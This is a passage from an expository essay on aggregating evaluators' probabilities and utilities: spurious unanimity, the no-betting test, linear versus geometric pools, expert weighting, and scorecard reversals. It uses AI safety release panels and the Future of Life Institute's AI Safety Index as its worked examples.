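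The name comes from cases like this one. Two people have a dollar each and care only about their expected winnings. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3. They bet their dollars against each other on it, and each expects to gain 33 cents. No single probability could lead both of them to expect a gain, because whatever one wins, the other loses.

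A second example shows why it would be wrong to reject every deal between people with different beliefs. A founder has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts its chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. An investor puts the chance at 30 per cent and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Both would accept the deal under either belief, so it passes this test and Levi's. Under the restricted condition, it wouldn't count as an agreement worth respecting, because the two disagree about the chance of success.

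Alice and Bob's agreement fails, because Alice prefers release only if the probability of s1 is below 0.25 and Bob only if it is above 0.5. The duel fails too, because the two men can't both have more than a five in six chance of winning. But Clara and Deniz pass even when Deniz puts s1 at 0.95, because both would prefer release at any probability between 0.5 and 0.6, such as Clara's own 0.55. Anything that passes Levi's test also passes this one, since any member's belief can then serve as the shared belief.

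Gilboa and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses no probabilities. It assigns weights to the affected people and calculates the weighted average of their utilities in each state. A shared belief that supports f exists if and only if, for every choice of weights, the average is higher under f than under g in at least one state.

Alice and Bob's agreement fails this version at equal weights, because holding then has the higher average utility in both states, so at least one of them must prefer to hold under any belief. The same happens whenever Alice's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.70. Rescaling either person's utilities can't help the agreement pass, because the test already covers every weighting.

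The proof of the converse uses a game. One player chooses a state, the other chooses an affected person, and the first player wins the amount that this person gains from f in that state. The first player can randomise over states, which amounts to choosing a shared belief, and the second can randomise over people, which amounts to choosing a set of weights. By the minimax theorem, the first player has a strategy that guarantees a positive expected gain exactly when the second has no strategy that prevents one.

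This makes the test practical when probabilities are hard to obtain. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator reviewing a trade between a pension fund and an investment bank. The regulator can see that both want the trade and can specify a suitable utility function for each, but doesn't know what either believes. They suggest asking the two institutions to produce one belief under which both would benefit. The chair of a safety panel could ask the same of its members, whereas Levi's test would require everybody's actual probabilities.

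When the outcomes are amounts of money and nobody likes risk for its own sake, an observer who sees a trade that fails the test can design a bet that at least some of the traders would accept, even if they had started with no risk. The observer can keep a fee and doesn't need to know the traders' probabilities. Trades that pass the test don't reveal a disagreement that an observer could exploit in this way.

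The main weakness is that the result can depend on states nobody considers possible. Suppose two investors each have 2 units of income. A joint project would give the first investor 3 and the second nothing in one state, and the reverse in another. Each is certain that the state favouring them will occur, so both want to invest. With only these two states, the agreement fails, because the first investor would invest only if the first state's probability were above 2/3, and the second only if it were below 1/3. Now add a third state that gives both of them 4. Both consider it impossible, but if all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3 and invest, so the agreement passes. A panel could make Alice and Bob's agreement pass in the same way, by adding a state in which outsiders use the released weights to find a reliable way of making AI systems safe.

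Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this problem in a related criterion by considering only weighted averages of the beliefs people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues prefer to allow any belief. Once we admit that at least one person must be wrong, they argue, we can't rule out that everyone is. They illustrate this with two people who both think the third of three states is at least as likely as the second. The only beliefs that would support their shared preference make the second state more likely than the third. If each person's probabilities are rough estimates, it seems hasty to exclude such beliefs just because both estimates rank the two states differently. For a safety panel, though, allowing only weighted averages seems a safer default, since otherwise someone must decide which remote possibilities belong in the model.

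The test also gives a panel no help when its members disagree, because it only approves or rejects rankings that everybody shares. A panel that fills the gap with averages may overturn agreements that the test approves. With Deniz at 0.95, the equal-weight pool puts s1 at 0.75. At that probability, Clara would prefer holding by 1.5 points and Deniz would prefer release by 2.5, so the panel releases. If Clara's points counted double, she would prefer holding by 3, and the panel would hold although both members want to release.

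### Fixing the weights and the scale

That example depends on how the panel compares Clara's points with Deniz's. The conditions of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler and of Billot and Qu don't determine this comparison, because they apply to one panel at a time and allow the weights to differ between panels. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, by Florian Brandl, instead looks for a single procedure that treats all panels consistently. The only procedure that meets the paper's axioms averages the members' beliefs with equal weights and adds up their utilities after rescaling each member's to run from 0 to 1.

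The main axiom, *restricted monotonicity*, concerns a member who starts out indifferent between all options, on a panel that is indifferent between f and g. If the member comes to prefer f to g, with a belief that gives the outcomes of f and g the same probabilities as the panel's belief did, then the panel must now prefer f too. Brandl limits the axiom to matching beliefs for the same reason that Gilboa and colleagues limit theirs to lotteries. The axiom implies their condition when combined with the requirement that a panel be indifferent between all options if every member is.

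Another axiom is *independence of redundant acts*. An option is redundant if some other option is just as good for every member. If members change their opinions only about redundant options, the panel's ranking of the rest must stay the same. The remaining axioms require that small changes in opinion have small effects, that no member can impose a belief on the panel, and that all members count alike.

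These axioms fix the weights in stages. The axioms on monotonicity, indifference, small changes and imposed beliefs imply that a member's weights can depend only on that member's own preferences. Independence of redundant acts then makes the weights constant, and treating the members alike makes them equal. The proof needs at least four outcomes and at least three members, some of whom may be indifferent to everything. It doesn't cover panels whose members' utilities are all either identical or exactly opposed.

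The procedure recommends holding in Alice and Bob's case but release in Clara and Deniz's. Clara's utilities run from 0 to 6, so her 1.5 points in favour of holding become 0.25, while Deniz's 2.5 points in favour of release become 0.5.

However, the theorem assumes a fixed list of outcomes, and the scale depends on that list. Suppose the panel adds a disaster that neither option could cause. Clara considers it no worse than the worst outcome already listed, while Deniz gives it −15. His utilities now run from −15 to 5, so his 2.5 points shrink to 0.125, and the panel holds. Deniz's views about releasing or holding haven't changed, but he has lost influence because he thinks an outcome irrelevant to the choice would be terrible. A safety panel that uses this procedure should therefore agree on its list of outcomes before it scores any options, and should expect the most extreme outcomes on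 the list to strongly affect the result.

### Settling the utilities without the beliefs

Most of these theorems determine both how to combine beliefs and how to combine utilities. Pivato and Tchouante think this is a mistake, because what a group should believe is a question about evidence, while how much each person's interests should count is a question of ethics. The right way to combine beliefs may also vary from case to case. For instance, Franz Dietrich's 2021 result resembles the one for the restricted condition but leads to geometric pools.

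Pivato and Tchouante therefore want a condition that fixes the utilities without restricting the beliefs. They use events to which nearly everyone assigns the same probabilities, despite their other disagreements. The idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who used it to explain why people can agree on the probabilities of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. The economist Mark Machina later called it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

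Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 1. One evaluator considers all values equally likely, while another thinks high values are more likely, with a density of 2x at x. The first gives a 50 per cent probability that the quantity is above one half, and the second gives 75 per cent. They disagree much less about whether a given decimal digit is even. The first gives 50 per cent for every digit, while the second gives 45 per cent for the first digit, 49.5 for the second and 49.95 for the third. The gap shrinks towards zero at later digits, as it does for any two beliefs with continuous densities.

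The condition applies to series of options that depend on later and later digits, or on similar events. If every member eventually prefers one series to another, the panel must not end up with the opposite preference. Pivato and Tchouante prove that, if all the members rank at least one pair of gambles the same way, the condition holds exactly when the panel's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. The panel may have any belief, even one unlike any member's.

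A separate condition constrains only the panel's beliefs, not its utilities. It requires the panel to respect a unanimous ranking of two options whenever both can lead only to the same two outcomes and everyone, including the panel, agrees which outcome is better. To meet this condition, the panel's belief must be a weighted average of the members' beliefs. A panel can adopt either condition without the other.

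This approach also deals with complementary ignorance. New information may completely change what Rosa thinks about a faulty component, but it hardly affects the probability she gives to a distant digit. So members can't agree about these events merely because they have seen different evidence.

Separating the two questions can save a panel some work. With equal weights on the utilities, holding has the higher average utility in both states for Alice and Bob. For Clara and Deniz, release has the higher average in both states, by 2.5 to 2 in s1 and by 3 to 2.5 in s2. Neither panel has to agree on a probability. Most panels will have to, though, and this condition doesn't help them do it. It also leaves the sizes of the weights open. The agreements it respects concern artificial bets that no safety panel would ever consider. It can justify adding up utilities, but it doesn't settle whether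 a panel should respect a particular unanimous vote.

### When everybody has the same range of beliefs

A panel can avoid all these difficulties by getting its members to agree on an exact probability, but this may not work if they agree only on a range, as the two politicians in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* do.

Two politicians are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first politician in state A and −70 in state B, and these values are reversed for the second. Both have Bewley preferences and think the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. For the first politician, the reform's expected utility runs from −50 to 10 over that range, so neither policy is at least as good as the other at every probability in the range. The same is true for the second.

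Neither politician therefore ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform. The paper gives an argument for respecting this kind of negative agreement, which is that people who withhold judgement have a reason for it, and the ordinary Pareto principle ignores that reason. The new requirement, called the *Pareto\* principle*, is that if no member ranks X at least as high as Y, the group shouldn't either.

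But the average utility of the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that gives the politicians equal weight must prefer the status quo whatever it believes, which violates the new principle. The politicians have the same set of beliefs but rely on different members of it. The first hesitates because A might have a probability of 0.8, and the second because it might have a probability of 0.2. No single belief would lead both to prefer the reform, so their agreement is no better founded than Alice and Bob's.

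The paper proves that this problem is general when, for each member, there is a pair of outcomes that only that member cares about. A group that follows the Pareto\* principle can then give positive weight to more than one member's utilities only if all those members have the same single, exact belief. Otherwise, only one member's utilities count. This condition is stricter than the one for the ordinary Pareto principle, which requires only that the members' ranges of belief overlap.

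One solution is to apply the principle only to options whose outcomes everybody ranks in the same way. Suppose both politicians value the reform at 30 in A and −70 in B, so it beats the status quo only if A has a probability above 0.7. The first gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo, because each considers some probability below 0.7 plausible. A group that used 0.8 alone would rank the reform higher and ignore their shared doubt. To respect such shared doubt in every case, the group's range must include some probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

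In general, if we pick one belief from each member's range, the group's range must contain some weighted average of the beliefs we picked. So the group can't discard a belief that all its members find plausible. But the group's range may be wide, and then it will often be unable to rank two options. A safety panel would then need a further rule to reach a recommendation, such as judging each option by the worst probability in the range.

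Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the Pareto\* principle to people who accept the same exact probabilities but are unsure of their own utilities. In this setting, the principle no longer makes one person decisive, provided that everyone is sure that some outcome is better than some other. For every way of picking one utility function from each member, the group's set of utility functions must include a weighted sum of those picked. A panel whose members are unsure only about values can therefore respect their hesitation and still give every member some weight.

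### How the rules treat the examples

The table applies the rules to the examples in which everybody prefers the same option. The last column gives the result of averaging the beliefs and the rescaled utilities with equal weights.

| Shared ranking | Restricted condition | Levi's test | No-betting test | Equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob: release | doesn't apply | fails | fails | hold |
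| The duel: fight | doesn't apply | fails | fails | don't fight |
| Clara and Deniz (0.55 and 0.95): release | doesn't apply | fails | passes | release, or hold if the list includes the disaster |
| Founder and investor: make the deal | doesn't apply | passes | passes | make the deal |
| Two investors, with the third state: invest | doesn't apply | fails | passes | don't invest |
| Rosa and Karim's logs: repair the filter and monitor | applies | passes | passes | repair the filter and monitor, which is the wrong plan |

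## When a pooled belief is better informed than the evaluators

A panel can hold more information than any of its members uses. Rosa and Karim's two sets of logs proved where the fault was only when combined.

Whether a panel should try to do better than its members depends on why their beliefs differ. The members may have seen different evidence, as Rosa and Karim have. They may have seen the same evidence but started from different *priors*, the probabilities they held before seeing it. Or one of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading a test result. A panel should combine private evidence, and it can hope that mistakes cancel out. If only the priors differ, the panel has no private evidence to combine and no mistakes to cancel, so the pooled belief is a compromise.

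### Evidence that only one member has

Mongin describes an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 per cent are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without showing it to anyone. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning zero or two.

Someone who drew white knows that the number is even only if the other person also drew white, so she answers 0.1. Someone who drew black answers 0.9. The observer can work out each person's colour from their answer, and so can tell whether the number is even.

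| Balls drawn | Answers | Equal-weight pool | What the answers prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | even |
| One white, one black | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | odd |
| Both black | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | even |

If both drew white, both consider an even number unlikely, and every weighted average of their answers also makes it unlikely. But the number is certain to be even. Neither person has reasoned badly, and their unanimity isn't spurious. If the observer offered them the same prize for betting correctly on odd or even, both would choose odd, with the same utilities and the same 90 per cent probability of winning. That choice would satisfy the restricted condition, Levi's test and the no-betting test.

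The example works only because the two people don't hear each other's answers. If they did, each would realise that the other had drawn white, and both would move to a probability of 1. The observer could then safely follow their agreement. Mongin suspects that for any fixed number of rounds of exchange, there is an example in which unanimity still misleads. A panel that discusses its evidence before voting avoids most of this problem, because its members can describe what they saw instead of leaving others to infer it from a number.

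Evidence is usually less conclusive than the colour of a ball. Suppose Rosa and Karim both start by giving the safeguards a 1 per cent chance of failing. Each then runs a separate test and reports 10 per cent. A probability of 1 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and 10 per cent to odds of 1 to 9, so each test has multiplied the odds by 11. If the tests are independent, both given that the safeguards will fail and given that they won't, the panel should multiply by 11 twice:

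(1/99) × 11 × 11 = 121/99

These odds correspond to a probability of 121/220, or 55 per cent. The linear and geometric pools both stay at 10 per cent, whatever weights the panel uses. With their earlier utilities, Rosa and Karim would both release the system if the probability were 10 per cent and hold it if the probability were 55 per cent. The panel therefore has a good reason to overrule their unanimous verdict, and Rosa and Karim should accept that decision once they have seen each other's results.

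The panel can't interpret these two reports without knowing what probabilities Rosa and Karim started with. If they had both started at 10 per cent, their tests would have provided no evidence either way, and the combined answer would be 10 per cent. If they had started at 30 per cent, both tests would have lowered their estimates, and the combined answer would be just under 3 per cent.

The panel also needs to know how much its members' evidence overlaps. If both members relied on the same test, the panel should count it once and stay at 10 per cent. Suppose instead that both had read the same incident report, which multiplied the odds by 5, and that their separate tests each multiplied the odds by a further 2.2. The combined odds would be (1/99) × 5 × 2.2 × 2.2, or a probability of about 20 per cent. Evaluators of the same system have often read the same documents, so a panel that treats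 their assessments as fully independent may badly overstate the risk.

Pennock and Wellman describe the general form of this calculation. A *supra-Bayesian* is a real or imaginary person with their own prior who treats the members' reported beliefs as evidence. This follows standard Bayesian theory, but the panel has to decide whose prior to use and how likely each combination of reports would be in each state. Asking the members for their evidence will usually be easier.

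### Different priors and the same evidence

If the members have shared all their evidence and still disagree, the panel may at least want its pooled belief to respond sensibly to new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, tests the two pools on a version of the duel with three possible states: the first man is the stronger fighter, the second man is the stronger fighter, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins only in the first state. Both men then learn that their weapons are equally good.

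| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | First man stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool, updated on the news | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Linear pool of the men's updated beliefs | – | – | – | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.805 |

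The first man again values winning at 1 and losing at −5, but the second is reckless and values losing at 0. If not fighting is worth 0 to both, averaging their utilities makes the duel worthwhile only when the first man's chance of winning is above 0.8. A group that pools linearly before the news will therefore fight, and a group that pools linearly afterwards won't, although both have the same information. Anyone who can delay the news until after the pooling can therefore choose whether the group fights. With the geometric pool, the group narrowly favours fighting whether it pools before or after the news.

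The linear pool gives two answers because updating it shifts weight towards whoever thought the news more likely. The first man gave equal weapons a probability of 0.9 and the second gave them 0.3, so the first man's belief gets three times the weight. If we instead ask both men again and average their new answers, their beliefs get equal weight. A panel could avoid the inconsistency by pooling once and then updating only the pooled belief, but that belief would soon stop being an equal average of what its members think.

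The geometric pool avoids the problem because it depends only on how likely each member considers one state relative to another:

p(s)/p(t) = [p_1(s)/p_1(t)]^w_1 × … × [p_n(s)/p_n(t)]^w_n

News that rules out other states doesn't change any member's ratio between s and t, so it doesn't change the panel's. Weaker evidence, such as a forecast of rain, makes some states less likely without ruling them out. It multiplies every member's ratio by the same factor, and the panel's ratio by that factor raised to the sum of the weights, so the weights have to add up to one. If they added up to two, the panel would treat one forecast as two independent ones.

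Dietrich proves that combining a geometric pool of beliefs with a linear combination of utilities is almost the only way for a panel to be consistent over time. The theorem covers panels that rank options by expected utility and meet three conditions. First, when everyone learns the same fact, the panel's new ranking must be its old one updated on that fact. Second, when the members have identical beliefs and are all indifferent between two options, the panel must be indifferent too. Third, small changes in the members' opinions must have only small effects. If the members' utilities stay fixed and there is always some state that they all consider possible, a panel meets these conditions exactly when its utility is a linear combination of theirs and its belief is a geometric pool with fixed weights.

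Learning a fact changes the members' beliefs but not their utilities, and Dietrich shows that the panel's utility therefore can't depend on the members' beliefs. It must be the same as it would be if they shared a belief, and in that case Harsanyi's theorem makes it a linear combination of the members' utilities.

For the beliefs, suppose the panel learns that either s or t is true. Each member's belief is then determined by the ratio of the probability of s to that of t, so the panel's ratio must be some function of the members' ratios. If r is a third state, the ratio of s to t equals the ratio of s to r multiplied by the ratio of r to t. The function must therefore preserve products, and the only continuous functions that do so raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to one because the panel has to adopt any belief that all its members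 share. The argument needs the third state because, with only two, learning which one is true leaves no uncertainty, and the linear pool also meets the conditions.

Dietrich's condition on unanimity is deliberately weaker than the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a group expects Brexit to harm the British economy, but some think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich's condition excludes such cases by applying only when people share all their beliefs, which few panels will ever do.

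*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* argues that a sensible decision maker would break the first condition, even though it looks harmless. Suppose one expert gives a 90 per cent chance that there is no outbreak of a disease and a 10 per cent chance that there is a mild one, while another is certain that there is a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated opinions has no reason to prefer either expert, but someone who also heard the earlier ones knows that the first expert thought an outbreak unlikely, and should trust the second more. Updating a linear pool of the earlier opinions gives the second expert more weight in this way, and leaves a probability of only 9 per cent for a mild outbreak. The geometric pool is undefined here because there is no state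 that both experts consider possible.

A geometric pool with fixed weights cannot adjust to reflect which members forecast better. After new evidence arrives, the pooled belief depends only on the members' updated beliefs, regardless of what they expected beforehand. This makes the pool consistent over time, but ignoring earlier forecasts is strange for a panel that hopes to learn from experience.

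*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* therefore proposes requiring the order of pooling and updating to be irrelevant only when the experts had agreed on the probability of every state that the news rules out, because the news is then no evidence about who is more credible. For experts advising a decision maker with a single utility function, this weaker requirement, one of Savage's axioms and two conditions on respecting unanimity together lead to the linear pool. Keeping the stronger requirement along with the two unanimity conditions makes one expert's belief decisive every time.

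### How the geometric pool can overrule people who want the same thing

The geometric pool meets the stronger requirement without making anyone a dictator, so it must violate one of the unanimity conditions. Suppose two engineers are looking for a fault in the filter, the monitor or the access controls. The first option repairs the filter and the monitor, and the second repairs the access controls. Both engineers consider the first option better than the second by 1 if the fault is in the filter or the monitor, and worse by 1 if it is in the access controls.

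| | Filter | Monitor | Access controls | Lead of the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Second engineer | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Linear pool | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Geometric pool | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

Both engineers slightly prefer the first option, and the geometric pool strongly prefers the second. Linear pooling reverses a shared ranking only when utilities differ as well as beliefs, but here the engineers want exactly the same thing. The filter and the monitor each have one engineer who thinks a fault there very unlikely, and the geometric average of 0.49 and 0.02 is only about 0.1. The access controls keep their 0.49. Rescaling the three numbers to add up to one then raises the access controls to 0.71, although both engineers had agreed on 0.49. (A member who wanted to sway the pool could exploit this by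 reporting a very low probability.)

If the panel lists "filter or monitor" as a single state, however, both engineers give it a probability of 0.51. The geometric pool then matches theirs and favors the first option by 0.02. So its recommendation can depend on how finely the panel divides the possibilities, whereas the linear pool's does not if the members' own probabilities stay the same. Dietrich doubts that they would stay the same, since splitting a state often makes people think of new possibilities and revise their probabilities. But the engineers here had both components in mind from the start.

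Pennock and Wellman cite Christian Genest's proofs that no rule can have all the advantages of both pools. If a rule adopts any belief that all the members share and gives the same probability to an event however the panel divides up the states, it must be a linear pool. If it is also consistent with updating, it must copy one member. In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) proposes avoiding this problem by giving up exact probabilities. Each expert states upper and lower limits on a probability and how much of a limited betting stake they would risk at each limit. Adding up the bets they would accept respects unanimity and is consistent with updating. The result behaves like the opinion of one cautious expert, but it doesn't give the panel a single probability to publish.

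Whether the geometric pool's 71 per cent is a mistake depends on where the engineers' beliefs came from. Suppose they started out thinking all three components equally likely, and then each read a separate set of logs that almost cleared a different one. If the logs are independent, combining the evidence gives the access controls a probability of about 92 per cent, so the geometric pool is correct to go above 49 per cent but does not go high enough. If both engineers read the same logs and merely had different hunches about the filter and the monitor, there is no reason to go above 49 per cent.

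*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* gives an example of complementary ignorance. Two people think that three horses are equally likely to win a race. One then learns privately that the first horse can't run, and the other learns that the second can't. Each now assigns a probability of one half to each of the two horses they think can still run. The linear pool gives the third horse a probability of one half, while the geometric pool correctly gives it a probability of 1.

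The geometric pool succeeds because each person's information gives some states probability zero, and a single zero removes a state from the pool. The same happens with Mongin's urn if the two people report probabilities for all four possible pairs of draws. If both drew white, white-white is the only pair that neither has ruled out. But evidence that only makes a state less likely produces no zeros, and in the two safeguard tests the geometric pool did no better than the linear one.

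Florian Brandl, whose paper contains the race, adds that the problem disappears if people can share what they know and have a common interest in doing so. He also notes that beliefs can differ for reasons other than information, as the duellists' beliefs plausibly do. A safety panel whose members want the same thing should therefore share its evidence before pooling. If confidentiality prevents that, the geometric pool may recover some of the information they can't share, but it may also create confidence that nobody's evidence supports.

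The two pools can also differ on whether failures tend to happen together. Suppose one engineer gives each of two safeguards a 1 per cent chance of failing, the other gives each a 20 per cent chance, and both consider the failures independent. The linear pool puts the chance that both safeguards fail at 2 per cent, while the geometric pool puts it at about 0.23 per cent. Under the linear pool, one failure is evidence that the pessimistic engineer is right, which makes a second failure more likely. That seems the better answer for a panel that doesn't know which engineer to believe. As Pennock and Wellman explain, if the model contains only two events and everybody considers them independent, the geometric pool keeps them independent, while the linear pool generally doesn't. The geometric pool generally loses the independence too if the model also contains a third event that depends on both,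 such as a disaster.

### Mistakes and track records

People with the same priors and the same evidence can still disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Averaging their beliefs helps because, whatever the truth turns out to be, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average of their individual squared errors. The most accurate person may still do better than the average.

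Pooling helps less when the evaluators make the same mistakes. If ten evaluators make independent errors of similar size, averaging reduces the typical error by about two thirds. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all trust the same flawed test, averaging reduces it by only about a quarter, and adding more evaluators barely helps. The choice of pooling method also matters more when the event is rare. If one evaluator puts a disaster at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, the linear pool gives about 5 per cent and the geometric pool about 1 per cent.

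A panel might do better by giving more weight to members who have been right before. The best-known method is risk analyst Roger Cooke's *classical model*. Experts answer test questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each unknown quantity, they give a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The method scores how well their ranges match what happened and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores. It discards experts below a threshold and combines the rest in a linear pool, with weights proportional to their scores. An expert whose ranges missed the true value on five questions out of ten would do very badly, because someone whose ranges were accurate would miss that often less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

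Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared these weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. The classical model scored higher in all but one study on the questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and scored the result on the rest, and the classical model scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. The score multiplies accuracy by precision. Equal weights were more accurate on the new questions, but the classical model usually scored higher because its ranges were much narrower.

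Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They randomly reshuffled the experts' answers within each panel and found that the real experts differed far more than the reshuffled ones. Some experts seem to be reliably better than others. Cooke helped run both tests of his own method, but they still give a panel some reason to prefer performance weights when it has good test questions. A safety panel should be more hesitant than most to use them, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcome the panel most needs to consider.

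If a panel does use such weights, it should apply them only to probabilities and not to utilities.

Rare catastrophes provide almost no track record. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 3 per cent. Each year without a disaster favours the first evaluator by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. If they start with equal weights, ten such years shift the weights only to about 55 and 45 per cent. The first evaluator would need about 144 such years to reach 95 per cent of the weight.

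Years without a disaster also favour the lower estimate when it is wrong. If the true chance is 3 per cent a year, there is a 74 per cent chance of ten years without a disaster, after which the evaluator who was right will have lost influence. A panel can instead test evaluators on more frequent events, such as how many trial attacks on the safeguards will succeed next month. That would expose an evaluator who is careless or overconfident in general, but it would provide much weaker evidence of who can judge the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

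## Reversals in scorecards and checklists

The members of many safety panels grade companies in several areas, or tick off the claims in an argument for releasing a system, without ever stating a probability. Combining their grades or ticks can still produce a result that contradicts a verdict all the members share, for much the same reason that averaging probabilities and utilities separately can.

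### A scorecard that overrules its reviewers

Suppose two reviewers score companies X and Y from 0 to 4 in two domains, testing and governance. They disagree about how well each company does in each domain and about how much each domain matters. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weights (testing, governance) | X's grades | Y's grades | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
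| Reviewer 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 4, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Averaged grades, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Reviewer 1 gives X a total of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 and Y a total of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8. Reviewer 2's weights and grades are the same but with the two domains swapped, so the totals are the same and both reviewers rank Y first. But if the panel averages the reviewers' grades, X gets 2.5 in both domains and Y gets 1.5, so the panel ranks X first whatever weights it gives the domains.

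Each reviewer gives X its high grade in the domain they consider less important. Reviewer 1 gives it a 4 for testing and Reviewer 2 gives it a 4 for governance, but neither 4 has a weight of more than 0.2 in that reviewer's own total. In the panel's total, each domain has a weight of 0.5.

The algebra is the same as for probabilities. Weights are also non-negative and add up to one, and X's lead in each domain replaces the difference in utility between two options. In each domain, the covariance between the reviewers' weights and X's lead is −0.6, so the two covariances add up to −1.2. Adding this to 1, X's lead on the averaged grades, gives −0.2, its average lead on the reviewers' own totals. As before, the reversal happens only because the reviewers disagree about both weights and grades.

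The panel could average the reviewers' totals instead, which would put Y first by 1.8 to 1.6. Its scorecard would then show X with the higher average grade in both domains but the lower total. The panel could also make the reviewers agree on weights before they grade. However, Reviewer 1 prefers Y only if testing has less than a quarter of the weight, and Reviewer 2 only if it has more than three quarters, so no agreed weights would lead both of them to put Y first.

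It is less clear on a scorecard which disagreements are about values. A reviewer might give testing a high weight because failures there would do the most harm, or because they seem the most likely. A grade depends both on what the company has done and on how much the reviewer demands of it. So it is hard to tell from a scorecard alone whether two reviewers who agree on a ranking have conflicting beliefs, conflicting values or both.

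### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a public scorecard of AI companies. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It published the fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July, and its website still lists that edition as current.

Seven reviewers from AI research and governance graded nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report flaws in its models and whether it has published a whistleblowing policy. Most of the evidence was public, although five companies also answered a survey.

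In each domain, a reviewer reads the evidence on four to ten indicators and gives each company a letter grade, which is converted to a number from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers decide which indicators matter most. The Institute assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get a company's overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

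Within a domain, this is ex ante aggregation. Reviewers apply their own weights to their own reading of the evidence, and the Institute averages the results. If every reviewer in a domain grades one company higher than another, the first company must also get the higher domain score. But the reviewers' own weights have no effect across domains, because all six domains count equally. A reviewer who thinks existential safety matters more than the other five domains together cannot make the overall score reflect that. If the two invented reviewers had used this procedure, X would have come first.

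Assigning domains to different reviewers can also reverse an agreement, even if everyone accepts equal weights. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one reviewer grades both domains and another grades only governance.

| | Testing: X, Y | Governance: X, Y | Average: X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 4, 1 | 0, 4 | 2, 2.5 |
| Second reviewer | – | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Domain score | 4, 1 | 1, 3.5 | 2.5, 2.25 |

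Each reviewer's own grades put Y first, but X has the higher overall score. The first reviewer's grades determine all of the testing score, where X is ahead, but only half of the governance score, where Y is ahead.

Small gaps between companies' scores mean little without a measure of how much the reviewers differed. In the Summer 2026 edition, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, and the Future of Life Institute published no spread for either average. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D instead of a D−, its overall score would have risen by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.0125, which is roughly the size of the gap.

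The domain letters seem to rank these two companies in the opposite order. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, where it gets a D− and Z.ai gets an F. The scores needn't contradict the reviewers, since each letter covers a range of scores. The Institute seems to round down, because xAI gets an F overall with a score of 0.65 and a D− is worth 0.7. If it also rounds domain scores down, an F could mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and Z.ai could have higher scores than Alibaba Cloud in the domains where their letters match.

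The published data are not enough to tell whether the Index contains a reversal. Checking would require each reviewer's grades and the weights they would give the six domains, and the published method has no step where reviewers weigh the domains against each other. A reversal is possible even when one company leads in every domain, as X does in the first invented scorecard. Between companies as far apart as Anthropic (2.66) and Mistral (0.33), a reversal would require a very strange pattern of grades, and nothing in the reviewers' published comments suggests such a pattern. A reversal is more plausible between companies with similar scores. The Institute could look for reversals by asking the reviewers who graded every domain to rank the companies overall.

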